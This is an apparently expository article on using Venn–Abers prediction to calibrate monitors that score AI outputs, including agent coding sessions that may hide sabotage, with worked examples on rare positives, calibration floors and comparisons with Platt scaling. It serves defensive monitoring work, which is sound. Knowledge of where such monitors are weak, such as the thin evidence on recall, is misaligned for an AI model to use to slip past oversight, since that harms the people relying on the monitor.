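# Venn–Abers Probability Intervals for Monitoring Rare Dangerous AI Outputs

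## Rare dangerous outputs and what a probability for them means

Venn–Abers prediction is a statistical method for turning a classifier's score into a probability. It gives two probabilities for each new case, and the gap between them shows how much the probability depends on the case's unknown label. The method is general, but it appeals to people who monitor very large streams of AI outputs for the few that are dangerous.

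A monitor is a system that scores each output of an AI model for danger and decides whether to pass it, block it or send it for review. The output may be a chat reply, a piece of code or the full record of what an AI agent did on a task. An output that is actually dangerous is a positive, and any other output is a negative. The base rate of a stream of outputs is the share that are positives. Labeling an output as positive or negative requires someone with enough expertise to read it and judge. This is slow and expensive when the output is a chemical synthesis route, or a long coding session that may contain a small act of sabotage.

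The few published figures suggest how rare the relevant events can be. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 1 in 10,000 messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and added that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. This figure is for messages in chatbot conversations, not dangerous model outputs, so it is only a guide to scale. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents covered tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate internal attacks, and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. However, alerts can be false positives, and the count excludes anything the monitor missed.

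### Precision at a low base rate

Most monitors give each output a score that rises with apparent danger, and flag every output whose score reaches a fixed threshold. Recall is the share of positives that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are positives, which is what a reviewer opening a flagged output most wants to know.

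Take a stream of 1,000,000 outputs with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The stream contains 100 positives, of which the monitor flags 90. It also contains 999,900 negatives, of which the monitor flags 9,999. The reviewers therefore receive 10,089 outputs, and 90 of these are dangerous, a precision of about 0.9%. In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

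precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When b is small, the second term of the denominator dominates. The same monitor has a precision of 48% at a base rate of 1 in 100 and about 8% at 1 in 1,000. To raise precision to 50% at 1 in 10,000 without losing recall, its designers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.009%.

The monitor can still be useful with a precision of 0.9%. Suppose a review costs $5, a dangerous output that gets through costs $1,000, and reviewers always recognise danger. Review then pays whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5/1,000, or 0.5%, so these flags are worth reviewing even though more than 99 in 100 are false alarms. If the base rate were half as high, the precision would drop to about 0.45% and the same review would lose money. Such decisions depend on differences between very small probabilities, so a score with no fixed meaning can't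 guide them.

### Calibration

A monitor's probabilities are calibrated if, among the outputs given probability p, a share p are dangerous. For example, about 2 in 100 of the outputs assigned 2% should be dangerous. Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, write the exact condition as E(Y | P) = P, where P is the predicted probability and Y is the label, here 1 for a dangerous output and 0 for any other. This condition applies to each group of outputs that share a probability, and it doesn't require the monitor to tell the dangerous outputs in a group from the rest.

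A monitor can therefore be calibrated without distinguishing dangerous outputs from safe ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a model that gives every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated. In the stream above, it would assign the same 0.01% to a recipe for nerve gas and a recipe for soup. A monitor that assigns 0.9% to the 10,089 flagged outputs and about 1 in 99,000 to the rest, which include the ten missed positives, is also calibrated, up to rounding. It is useful because the flagged outputs make up about 1% of the traffic but contain most of the dangerous ones.

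The reverse failure, in which a monitor ranks outputs well but its scores are wrong as probabilities, is at least as common. A monitor ranks well if dangerous outputs tend to score higher than others, which depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score and the threshold by ten leaves the order, the recall and the false positive rate unchanged, but makes the scores ten times smaller when read as probabilities. Training data can produce a much larger error. Developers often train a scorer on a mixture in which half the examples are dangerous, since a random sample of real traffic would contain hardly any. If a score of 90% is correct for that mixture, outputs of this kind are nine times as common among dangerous outputs as among the rest. In a stream where 1 output in 10,000 is dangerous, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.09%.

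Expected calibration error, the usual single-number summary of such errors, is a poor guide when positives are rare. It is the gap between the stated probability and the actual share of positives, averaged over all outputs. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that assigns every output a probability of zero has an expected calibration error of only 0.0001, which looks excellent. A small labelled sample is also not enough to confirm an error that low. For probabilities grouped into fixed bins, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove an upper confidence bound on the error that holds for independent draws from any distribution. With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.077 above the measured error, a margin about 770 times the base rate.

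### Exchangeability

To turn scores into probabilities, a team needs a calibration set of labelled outputs that it did not use to train the scorer. The probabilities apply to a new output only if that output and the labelled ones are exchangeable. Random variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering.

Suppose a log holds three outputs, exactly one of them dangerous, and a reviewer reads them in random order, labeling the dangerous output 1 and the others 0. The labels come out as 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 0 or 0, 0, 1, each with probability one third. Reordering the labels doesn't change the probability of a sequence, so the labels are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a reviewer who finds the dangerous output first knows that the other two are harmless. If the reviewer instead reads in chronological order and the dangerous output always comes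 last, only 0, 0, 1 can occur, and the labels are not exchangeable. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, so exchangeability is the weaker assumption.

Random sampling is the simplest way to get exchangeability. Suppose a team draws 1,001 outputs at random from June's traffic, labels 1,000 of them as the calibration set and holds one back. Any of the 1,001 was equally likely to be the one held back, so it is exchangeable with the calibration set. This is true even if June included a burst of near-identical replies to a single user, because the exchangeability comes from the random draw.

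A live monitor scores outputs that arrive after the team has finished labelling. For an output from early July, exchangeability means assuming that it resembles a random draw from June. This is reasonable, though only roughly true, while the model, its users and the product around it stay much the same. The same justification doesn't apply to a sample that the team picked because the outputs looked interesting, or to a set of test prompts that the developers wrote.

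### What five positives can show

Suppose a team labels 1,000 random outputs and finds five positives. The natural estimate of the base rate is 0.5%, which is far higher than in the stream above but plausible for traffic that an earlier filter has already singled out. How far off could this estimate be?

A standard answer is the binomial confidence interval that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. It contains every base rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. The lower end, about 0.16%, is the rate at which only 2.5% of samples of this size would contain five or more positives. The upper end, about 1.16%, is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain five or fewer. If the sampling were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true base rate.

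Uncertainty about the base rate makes precision uncertain too. A monitor with a known recall of 90% and a known false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 31% at a base rate of 0.5%, about 13% at the lower end of the base rate's interval, and about 51% at the upper end. This spread comes from the base rate alone, and uncertainty about recall would add to it.

More labels help only in so far as they bring more positives:

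| Positives found | Outputs labelled | 95% interval for the base rate | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.16% to 1.16% | about 7 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.0016% to 0.0117% | about 7 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.37% to 0.66% | about 1.8 |

The team in the second row has labelled a hundred times as many outputs as the team in the first. It now knows that dangerous outputs are much rarer in its stream, but the relative uncertainty in its estimate of the base rate is no smaller.

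The point is even clearer for recall, which depends only on the positives. If the monitor flags four of the five positives, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its recall runs from about 28% to over 99%. If it also flags 10 of the 995 negatives, the interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The thousand labels therefore give a usable estimate of the false positive rate but almost no information about recall. Another 10,000 labelled negatives would narrow the interval for the false positive rate but leave the interval for recall unchanged. Five examples also seem too few to show how varied dangerous outputs are. If they are five versions of one request, they are weak evidence about any other kind.

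IT Brief UK also relayed OpenAI's claim that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. That is encouraging, but it is recall only on incidents that people noticed, and a monitor matters most for the ones they miss.

Finding more positives by random sampling takes a lot of labeling. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains no positives about 90% of the time. A team needs 50,000 labels to expect five positives, which takes nearly 1,700 hours at two minutes a label. It could label flagged outputs instead. With the monitor of the first example, about 560 flagged outputs would yield five positives on average. But the share of positives among flagged outputs is about 89 times the base rate, and a sample of them contains none of the positives that the monitor missed. A team that samples both flagged and unflagged outputs at known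 rates can correct for the difference by weighting its labels, though the calibration set and the stream are then no longer exchangeable in the ordinary sense.

### Venn prediction and conformal prediction

Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov introduced Venn prediction in 2003 in *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting*. They wanted forecasts that would be calibrated automatically on finite data. They stated that no method giving a single probability can achieve this in their sense, so they allowed a small set of probabilities, one for each label the case might have. A Venn predictor tries each possible label for the new case, groups the case with similar labelled cases, and reports the share of positives in the group. The method is named after the logician John Venn, who had examined the problem of which group to choose. A large group gives a stable share but mixes unlike cases, while a small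 group contains more similar cases but gives a less stable share.

The simplest Venn predictor ignores the scores and puts all outputs into one group. With five positives among 1,000 labelled outputs, it gives 5/1,001 and 6/1,001, or about 0.50% and 0.60%. This pair reflects only the effect of one unknown label, so it is much narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval and is not a confidence interval for the base rate.

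The Venn–Abers version first appeared in Vovk's short note *Venn predictors and isotonic regression* (2012), which he and Petej then developed into their longer paper. This version forms the groups by isotonic regression, which fits the best function that never decreases as the score rises. Earlier work had used isotonic regression to produce a single probability, which was sometimes badly calibrated, and Vovk's modification was meant to fix that. "Abers" combines the initials of Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman, who published the underlying technique in 1955.

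Conformal prediction, a better-known method from the same school, also relies on exchangeability, but it outputs a set of labels that contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. For a monitor, the possible sets are "safe", "dangerous", both labels or neither. This guarantee can be nearly useless when positives are rare. If 1 output in 10,000 is dangerous, a predictor that always answers "safe" is right for 99.99% of outputs and misses every positive. Some variants give the guarantee separately for each label, which rules out such a predictor, but they still output sets. An output marked with both labels might have a 1% or a 40% chance of being dangerous, and a reviewer with a long queue would treat the two very differently. Vovk and colleagues made the related complaint that people easily mistake the p-values used to build conformal sets for probabilities.

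## A monitor calibrated on 1,000 outputs, five of them dangerous

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. A team has trained a scorer. To calibrate it, the team labels 1,000 outputs that were not used in training, drawn at random from the monitor's traffic. Five are dangerous, and they rank 1st, 3rd, 4th, 10th and 50th when the outputs are sorted from highest score to lowest. No two outputs have the same score.

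The scorer ranks well, since all five dangerous outputs are in the top 5% of the scores. But the ranking alone doesn't give the team a probability for a new output. If the next output scores just below rank 4, two of the three outputs just above it are dangerous and the five just below it are harmless. The estimated probability depends on which of these the team counts.

### Pooling adjacent violators

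Isotonic regression considers only functions that never fall as the score rises and picks the one that makes the observed labels most likely. The standard algorithm for finding it is pooling adjacent violators, which Vovk and Petej describe as repeatedly merging neighbouring blocks.

Each output starts as its own block, with its label, 1 or 0, as the block's value. The values should never rise from one block to the next down the ranking. Wherever a block has a higher value than the one just above it, the two are violators, and the algorithm merges them into one block whose value is the share of positives in it. It repeats this until no violators remain.

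In the example, rank 1 has the value 1 and rank 2 has the value 0, which is allowed. Rank 3 has the value 1, which is higher than the 0 above it, so ranks 2 and 3 merge into a block with the value 1/2. Rank 4 also has the value 1, so it joins them and the block rises to 2/3. This is still below the 1 at the top, so the merging stops there. Ranks 5 to 9 are all 0. The positive at rank 10 merges with rank 9 to give 1/2, then with rank 8 to give 1/3, and so on up to rank 5, where the block reaches 1/6. The next block up has the value 2/3, so there is no further violation. In the same way, the positive at rank 50 absorbs the 39 negatives above it. The fit has five blocks:

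| Ranks | Outputs | Positives | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 5 to 10 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 11 to 50 | 40 | 1 | 1/40 |
| 51 to 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 0 |

A graph of the running count of positives against rank gives the same numbers. The count rises from 0 at rank 0 to 5 at rank 1,000. A string stretched tightly over the top of the points bends at ranks 1, 4, 10 and 50, and the slopes of its straight pieces are 1, 2/3, 1/6, 1/40 and 0.

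Every fitted value is the share of positives in a block, so the blocks can serve as the groups of a Venn predictor. But the highest and lowest values are hard to believe as probabilities for new outputs. The probability of 1 is based on a single output, and the probability of 0 applies to 95% of the traffic because none of 950 outputs happened to be dangerous.

### Adding the new output twice

A Venn–Abers predictor includes the new output in the fit, once with each possible label. In Vovk and Petej's original version, the team also retrains the scorer for each label. Two training runs for every output would be out of the question for most monitors. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, introduced an inductive version that trains the scorer only once:

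1. Split the labelled outputs at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the scorer on the training set.
3. Score every output in the calibration set.
4. When a new output arrives, score it, add it to the calibration set with label 0, and fit isotonic regression. The fitted value at the new output is p0.
5. Change the new output's label to 1 and fit again. The fitted value at the new output is now p1.

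The lower value p0 is always smaller than the upper value p1. The next section covers the guarantee that one of the two is calibrated.

Four new outputs show how p0 and p1 behave. The first scores above every calibration output. If it is labeled 1, it sits just above another positive at rank 1, so it doesn't need to be pooled with the negatives below, and p1 is 1. If it is labeled 0, it is a negative ranked above all five positives. Pooling merges it with ranks 1 to 4 to form a block of five outputs, three of them positive, so p0 is 3/5.

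The second output scores just below rank 4. If it is labeled 1, it joins the block above (ranks 2 to 4), which then has three positives among four outputs, so p1 is 3/4. If it is labeled 0, it joins the block below (ranks 5 to 10), which then has one positive among seven outputs, so p0 is 1/7.

The third output scores just below rank 20. With label 0, it adds a negative to the block from rank 11 to rank 50, so p0 is 1/41. With label 1, it splits this block. It merges with the ten negatives at ranks 11 to 20, giving a p1 of 1/11, and ranks 21 to 50 form a separate block with the value 1/30.

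The fourth scores just below rank 500. With label 0, it sits among other negatives, so p0 is 0. With label 1, it merges with the 450 negatives above it, up to rank 51, so p1 is 1/451.

| Position of the new output | p0 | p1 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above rank 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Just below rank 4 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Just below rank 20 | 1/41 = 0.024 | 1/11 = 0.091 | 0.067 |
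| Just below rank 500 | 0 | 1/451 = 0.0022 | 0.0022 |

The method also works for graded labels, such as a severity rating from 0 to 10. Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, add the new case once with the lowest possible label and once with the highest to get an interval for the average rating. Labels of 0 and 1 are a special case.

### Where the interval is wide

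The interval is widest for a new output placed just below rank 4, where the fitted probability drops from 2/3 to 1/6. An output on the edge between two blocks joins the upper one if its trial label is 1 and the lower one if it is 0, so its interval covers the whole drop and a little more. These blocks are also small, with three and six outputs, so one extra label changes their share of positives much more than it would in a block of 950.

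A team is likely to put its threshold for blocking outputs in the same place, because outputs change there from mostly dangerous to mostly harmless. If the team blocks everything with a probability above 50%, an output just below rank 4 could be blocked or allowed, and the calibration set contains too few positives to decide. More positives would usually split the single large drop into several smaller ones, provided that danger falls off gradually with the score. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the general point that the set of probabilities widens in small samples, where isotonic regression tends to overfit, and narrows as the calibration set grows.

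The interval looks narrow in the bulk of the traffic, and its upper end there depends mainly on the number of negatives. For a new output just below rank 500, the upper value is 1 divided by one more than the number of negatives between rank 50 and that output, which gives 1/451. If the scorer had ranked all five positives in the top five places, the upper value would fall only to 1/496. With ten times as many negatives in the same stretch of scores, and still no positives there, it would fall to about a tenth of 1/451.

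This limits how low the upper value can go. Vovk and colleagues note that it can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of negatives in the calibration set. With 995 negatives, the minimum is 1/996, or about 0.1%. In this example, even an output that scores below all 1,000 has an upper value of 1/951. If 1 output in 10,000 in a stream is dangerous, a calibration set of this size therefore can't give any output an upper value below about ten times the base rate. The team would need at least 9,999 negatives to get an upper value as low as the base rate. Similarly, the lower value can't exceed 5/6 when the calibration set has five positives.

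The lower value of 0 in the bulk is also fragile. Suppose the dangerous output at rank 50 had been at rank 600. The interval just below rank 500 would then run from 0.17% to 0.34%, so its lower end would be almost as high as its upper end is now. Just below rank 20, the upper value would stay at 9.1% but the lower value would fall from 2.4% to 0.17%. One positive in an unexpected place can change the interval over most of the ranking. With only five positives, the team has little idea how often this happens.

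For review decisions, the pair divides new outputs into three groups. With the costs used earlier, review is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 0.5%. Both values are above 0.5% for outputs that score above rank 50, so review is worthwhile. Both are under 0.5% below about rank 249, so it isn't. Between those ranks, which is about 20% of the traffic, only the upper value is above 0.5%, so the two values lead to different decisions.

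The evidence seems to justify that disagreement. The calibration set contains 199 outputs from rank 51 to rank 249, none of them dangerous. If 0.5% of such outputs were dangerous, a sample of 199 would contain no dangerous ones about 37% of the time. The team can't tell from these labels whether reviewing this part of the traffic is worth the money, and a single probability would have hidden that uncertainty.

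### Merging the pair into one number

Many systems accept only one probability per output, so the pair has to be merged into a single number p. Vovk and Petej do this using regret, the extra loss from using p instead of the value that goes with the true label. That value is p1 if the output is dangerous and p0 if it is harmless. They choose p so that the regret is the same in both cases, which makes the larger of the two regrets as small as possible.

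The result depends on how one measures loss. Log loss is −ln p for a dangerous output and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it punishes a confident mistake very heavily. The regret is ln(p1/p) if the output is dangerous and ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p)) if it is harmless. Setting the two equal gives

p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1).

Squared loss is the squared difference between the probability and the label. The two regrets are then (1 − p)² − (1 − p1)² and p² − p0², and setting these equal gives

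p = p1 − (p1² − p0²)/2.

In the example the two formulas agree closely:

| Position of the new output | p0 | p1 | Midpoint | Merged, log loss | Merged, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above rank 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Just below rank 4 | 0.143 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Just below rank 20 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.058 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| Just below rank 500 | 0 | 0.00222 | 0.00111 | 0.00221 | 0.00221 |

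In the last two rows the merged number is close to the upper value. This always happens when both values are small. In the log-loss formula the denominator is then close to 1, which leaves p1. In the squared-loss formula the squares are tiny compared with p1 itself. Vovk and Petej rewrite the second formula as

p = m + (p1 − p0)(1/2 − m),

where m is the midpoint of p0 and p1. The merged number is the midpoint moved towards 1/2. When m is close to 0, the move is almost half the width of the interval, and half the width is exactly the distance from the midpoint to p1.

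A small overstatement on each output adds up because nearly all of the traffic is in the bulk. For 1,001 new outputs, one in each of the gaps above, between and below the calibration scores, the lower values add up to 3.9 and the upper values to 13.9. The log-loss merged values add up to about 12.0 expected dangerous outputs, a rate of 1.20%. The team found five in 1,000, and the 95% confidence interval for the base rate reaches only 1.16%. Nearly 4.5 of the 12 come from below rank 50, where the calibration set has no positives.

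A cautious team may not mind. With the costs above, it would review every output down to about rank 248, which is nearly a quarter of the traffic and includes almost all of the undecided part. But anyone who used the merged numbers to estimate how many dangerous outputs the model produces would get a badly wrong answer.

Vovk and Petej don't recommend replacing the pair with one number in practice. They introduced the formulas to compare Venn–Abers predictors with methods that give a single probability, and they regard the size of the gap as valuable information about uncertainty. Merging also gives up the theorem's guarantee that one value of the pair is calibrated, because the merged number is usually neither of them.

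### Using every label for calibration

The inductive version divides the labelled outputs between training and calibration, which is a hard choice when positives are scarce. Suppose the team had 5,000 labelled outputs, 25 of them dangerous, and set aside 1,000 for calibration. On average, 20 positives would be used to train the scorer and five to calibrate it.

Cross Venn–Abers prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in the same paper, borrows the idea of cross-validation to use every label for both purposes. The team splits the 5,000 outputs at random into five parts, called folds, of 1,000 each. It trains a scorer on four of the folds and uses the remaining fold as the calibration set, then repeats this until each fold has served once for calibration. Each of the 25 positives now calibrates one scorer and helps to train the other four. A new output gets five pairs, one from each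 scorer and its fold, and the predictor merges them into

p = G(p1) / (G(1 − p0) + G(p1)),

where G is the geometric mean over the folds. With one fold's pair, this is the log-loss formula from before, and the derivation is the same except that it adds up the regrets over the folds.

The geometric mean matters when the folds disagree. Suppose there are only two folds, and the new output falls just below rank 20 for one scorer and just below rank 500 for the other. With the pairs from the table above, the merged probability is about 1.4%, although the first fold alone would give 8.5%. A scorer that gives a dangerous output a low score can therefore greatly lower the merged probability. In their newer work on graded labels, Petej and Vovk merge each fold's pair first and then take the ordinary average, which would give about 4.5% here.

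Pooling the folds doesn't remove the floor on the probabilities for the bulk of outputs. Each scorer is calibrated only against the negatives in its own fold, and Vovk and colleagues show that the merged probability can't be lower than 1/(k + 2), where k is the size of the largest fold. With folds of 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%, much the same as for the single calibration set, even though the team has labelled five times as many outputs.

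The method is also awkward with very few positives. If the team had only the five positives from the main example and split the 1,000 outputs at random into five folds of 200, there would be a 96% chance that at least one fold contained no positives. Such a fold would give every new output a lower value of 0 and an upper value that depends only on how many negatives score higher than that output.

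There is no proof that cross Venn–Abers predictions are calibrated. Vovk and colleagues say their experiments suggest that they are, and present good empirical performance as the method's advantage. For a monitor of rare events this is a trade-off, because calibrating on all the positives means giving up the guarantee that comes with the other version, which leaves most of them out of the calibration set.

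### Computing cost

The team can compute the probability pairs in advance, so the monitor doesn't have to fit isotonic regression twice for every new output. A pair depends only on where the new score falls among the calibration scores. With 1,000 different calibration scores there are 1,001 gaps, so the team can store a table with a pair for each gap and each exact tie.

Vovk and colleagues give algorithms that fill in this table in time proportional to k, the number of calibration outputs, once the scores have been sorted, which takes time proportional to k log k. The monitor then finds the right entry by binary search, which halves the list of candidates at each step. This takes about 10 comparisons for 1,000 calibration outputs and about 20 for a million.

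Venn–Abers calibration can still add a large percentage to prediction time when the scorer is very fast. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested calibration methods on 21 classifiers for tabular data and found that Venn–Abers calibration raised the processor time for predictions by 139.5% on average, compared with 47.1% for Platt scaling. Many of those classifiers do very little computation per prediction. If the scorer is itself a language model that reads the whole output, 10 comparisons add almost nothing to the total time. The cross version adds much more, because using five folds requires training five scorers and computing five scores for each new output.

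### Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the same labels

The two older methods for turning scores into probabilities are plain isotonic regression, without the new output, and Platt scaling. John Platt's method assumes that the probability follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid,

1 / (1 + exp(As + B)),

where s is the score. The team chooses the two numbers A and B to minimise log loss on the calibration set. To avoid extreme answers, Platt replaces the labels with smoothed targets. With five positives and 995 negatives, the target is 6/7 instead of 1 for each positive and 1/997 instead of 0 for each negative.

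Isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction use only the order of the scores, but Platt scaling depends on their values. The example so far gives only ranks, so the table uses two alternative assumptions about the scores. In the first, the score drops by the same amount each time the rank doubles, which spreads out the scores at the top of the ranking. In the second, the score drops by the same amount from each rank to the next. For isotonic regression, a new output takes the fitted value of the calibration output with the nearest score.

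| Position of the new output | Isotonic regression | Platt, top spread out | Platt, even spacing | Venn–Abers pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above rank 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Just below rank 4 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.143 to 0.75 |
| Just below rank 20 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.024 to 0.091 |
| Just below rank 500 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0 to 0.0022 |

When the top scores are spread out, Platt scaling gives sensible probabilities, and all four lie inside the Venn–Abers intervals. With the same ranking and labels but evenly spaced scores, it fails at the top, giving a probability of 5% to outputs whose neighbours are mostly dangerous. This happens because a sigmoid that is smooth over 1,000 evenly spaced scores can't fall steeply enough within the first ten or so.

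The smoothed targets make this worse. The 995 negative targets of 1/997 add up to almost 1, so the smoothing in effect adds one more positive, spread evenly over the ranking. To fit it, the curve has to extend far into the bulk of the ranking, which flattens it at the top. With the original labels of 0 and 1, the probability at the top would be about a third instead of 5%. The extra positive would hardly matter if there were hundreds of real ones, but here there are only five.

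Vovk and colleagues' main criticism of Platt scaling is also about shape, since the best curve is often far from a sigmoid. They point to support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, whose scores tend to cluster around −1 and 1 even for uncertain cases. In their illustration, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best achievable log loss is 0.72 bits per case, but a sigmoid applied to the clustered scores can't do better than 0.81.

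If the sigmoid fits, Platt scaling has an advantage for rare events. It uses all 1,000 outputs to estimate two numbers, so it can give most outputs lower probabilities than counting alone would support. Just below rank 500 it gives 0.06%, compared with a Venn–Abers upper value of 0.22%. Its probabilities for the calibration outputs also add up to the sum of the targets, 5.3, so they don't inflate the total as the merged Venn–Abers numbers do. But the 0.06% is extrapolated from the assumed curve, because no positives were found near that score. It is also outside the range between the two smoothed targets, here 0.10% and 86%. This can happen because a sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 at extreme scores, although Vovk and colleagues state that Platt's predictions always stay within that range.

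Plain isotonic regression makes no assumption about shape, but it is weak at the two ends. It gives a probability of 0 to everything well below rank 50. If even one such output is dangerous, the log loss is infinite. A probability of 0 also means that no review in this part of the traffic would ever seem worthwhile, however much damage a missed output could do. The problem also occurs outside constructed cases. Vovk and colleagues got an infinite log loss from isotonic regression with all six scorers they tested on a calibration set of 1,000.

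A reviewer of their paper suggested a simple repair: add two dummy cases to the calibration set before fitting, a negative with an infinitely high score and a positive with an infinitely low one. In the example, this lowers the fitted value at rank 1 from 1 to 3/5 and raises the value below rank 50 from 0 to 1/951, or about 0.1%. The 3/5 is the Venn–Abers lower value for an output scoring above the whole calibration set, and the 1/951 is the upper value for an output scoring below it. The repair avoids probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 with a single fit, but it gives every output from rank 51 down the same 0.1%. The Venn–Abers upper value still distinguishes these outputs, falling from 4.8% just below rank 51 to 0.22% just below rank 500.

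## What the validity guarantee promises that monitor

The team in the example receives two probabilities for every new output, and a theorem of Vovk and Petej guarantees that one of them is perfectly calibrated. It is the value that goes with the output's true label: p1 if the output is dangerous and p0 if it is harmless. Call this the selected value. With Y for the true label, the theorem states that

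E(Y | p_Y) = p_Y.

For example, one in six outputs with a selected value of 1/6 is dangerous. The theorem holds for any scorer, however poor, and for a calibration set of any size, even one with no positives. Vovk and Petej state it for independent draws from one distribution, but their proof uses only exchangeability.

### The proof by shuffling

Suppose we add the new output, with its true label, to the 1,000 calibration outputs and forget which of the 1,001 is new. Isotonic regression fitted to all of them divides them into blocks and gives each block a value equal to its share of positives. The monitor computes this same fit when it tries the correct label, so the selected value is the value of the new output's block.

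Exchangeability means each of the 1,001 outputs is equally likely to be the new one. Suppose the new output is in a block of six with one positive. It is equally likely to be any of the six, so the probability that it is dangerous is 1/6, which is also the block's value. The same reasoning applies to every block and every collection of 1,001 outputs the team might have drawn, so the probability and the block's value are also equal on average over all of them.

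The proof doesn't depend on how isotonic regression chooses the blocks. It works for any grouping rule that ignores the order in which the outputs arrived, so the theorem covers all Venn predictors.

A collection of four outputs is small enough to check by hand. Call them A, B, C and D, from highest to lowest score, and let A and C be dangerous. Isotonic regression gives A the value 1, pools B and C at 1/2, and gives D the value 0. Any of the four could be the new output, with the other three as the calibration set:

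| New output | True label | p0 | p1 | Selected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The last column is calibrated. The value 1/2 occurs twice, once for a dangerous output and once for a harmless one. The p0 and p1 columns are not calibrated. A and B both have a p1 of 1, but only A is dangerous. C and D both have a p0 of 0, but C is dangerous.

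### Nobody knows which value is the calibrated one

The monitor has to act on an output before anyone knows its label, and the label determines which of the two values is the selected one. For an output just below rank 4, the selected value is 75% if the output is dangerous and 14% if it is not. The guarantee therefore helps mainly when the two values are close, and Vovk and Petej call the prediction useful only in that case.

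At the other extreme, the guarantee is trivial when the interval runs from 0 to 1, because the selected value then equals the label, 1 for a dangerous output and 0 for a harmless one. A Venn predictor that puts every output in its own group always gives this interval. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* uses the same construction to show that a valid set of predictions can be uninformative.

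Venn–Abers predictors can also produce an interval from 0 to 1, and a very good scorer makes this more likely. Suppose the scorer had ranked the five dangerous outputs in the top five places. A new output just below the fifth would join the positives above it if its trial label were "dangerous" and the negatives below it if its trial label were "safe", so its interval would run from 0 to 1. Even with a perfectly ranked calibration set, the guarantee would be uninformative for an output that falls between the two classes.

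### The interval can miss the true probability

Manokhin and Grønhaug write that the Venn–Abers interval is "guaranteed to contain the true probability" when the data are independent draws from one distribution. This common reading of the theorem is wrong, but their measurements don't depend on it because they evaluate single merged probabilities.

The simplest Venn predictor, which ignores the scores, refutes the claim. It gives every new output the interval from k/(n + 1) to (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of positives among n calibration outputs. The theorem applies to this predictor. Suppose the team labels 1,000 outputs from a stream in which exactly 0.5% are dangerous. Because the predictor ignores the scores, the true probability of danger, given what it uses, is 0.5% for every new output. With five positives, the interval runs from 0.4995% to 0.5994%, which includes 0.5%. With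 four, it ends at 0.4995%, and with six, it starts at 0.5994%, so both intervals miss 0.5%. A sample of 1,000 contains exactly five positives about 18% of the time, so this valid interval misses the true probability in about 82% of samples.

More labels make the interval less likely to contain the true rate, because its width, 1/(n + 1), shrinks much faster than the sampling error in k/n. With 10,000 labels the interval contains the true rate in about 6% of samples, and with 100,000 labels in fewer than 2%.

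The theorem still holds because it groups outputs by their selected value, not by the pair they received. A selected value of 5/1,001 arises when the calibration set has five positives and the new output is harmless, or when the calibration set has four positives and the new output is dangerous. The second case makes up exactly 5/1,001 of these cases, as calibration requires. But if the calibration set has nine positives, every new output gets the pair 0.90% and 1.00%, although only 0.5% of these outputs are dangerous.

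The claim also fails if "true probability" means the probability given the full text of an output. Suppose the text determines whether an output is dangerous, so that careful reviewers would always agree. Then each output's true probability is either 0 or 1, and the interval just below rank 20, from 2.4% to 9.1%, contains neither value.

This matters for the review rule in the example, which sends an output to review when both values are above the break-even point of 0.5%. The rule is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reviews will be worth their cost. Suppose the true rate is 0.3% and the team uses the predictor that ignores the scores. About 8% of samples of 1,000 contain six or more positives, which puts both values above 0.5%. The team would then review every output at a loss.

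### The average values bracket the base rate

Vovk and Petej derive a weaker promise from the theorem that is easier to interpret. The selected value is calibrated, so on average it equals the base rate. It is also always one of the two values, so it can't be below the lower one or above the upper one. It follows that

E(p0) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ E(p1).

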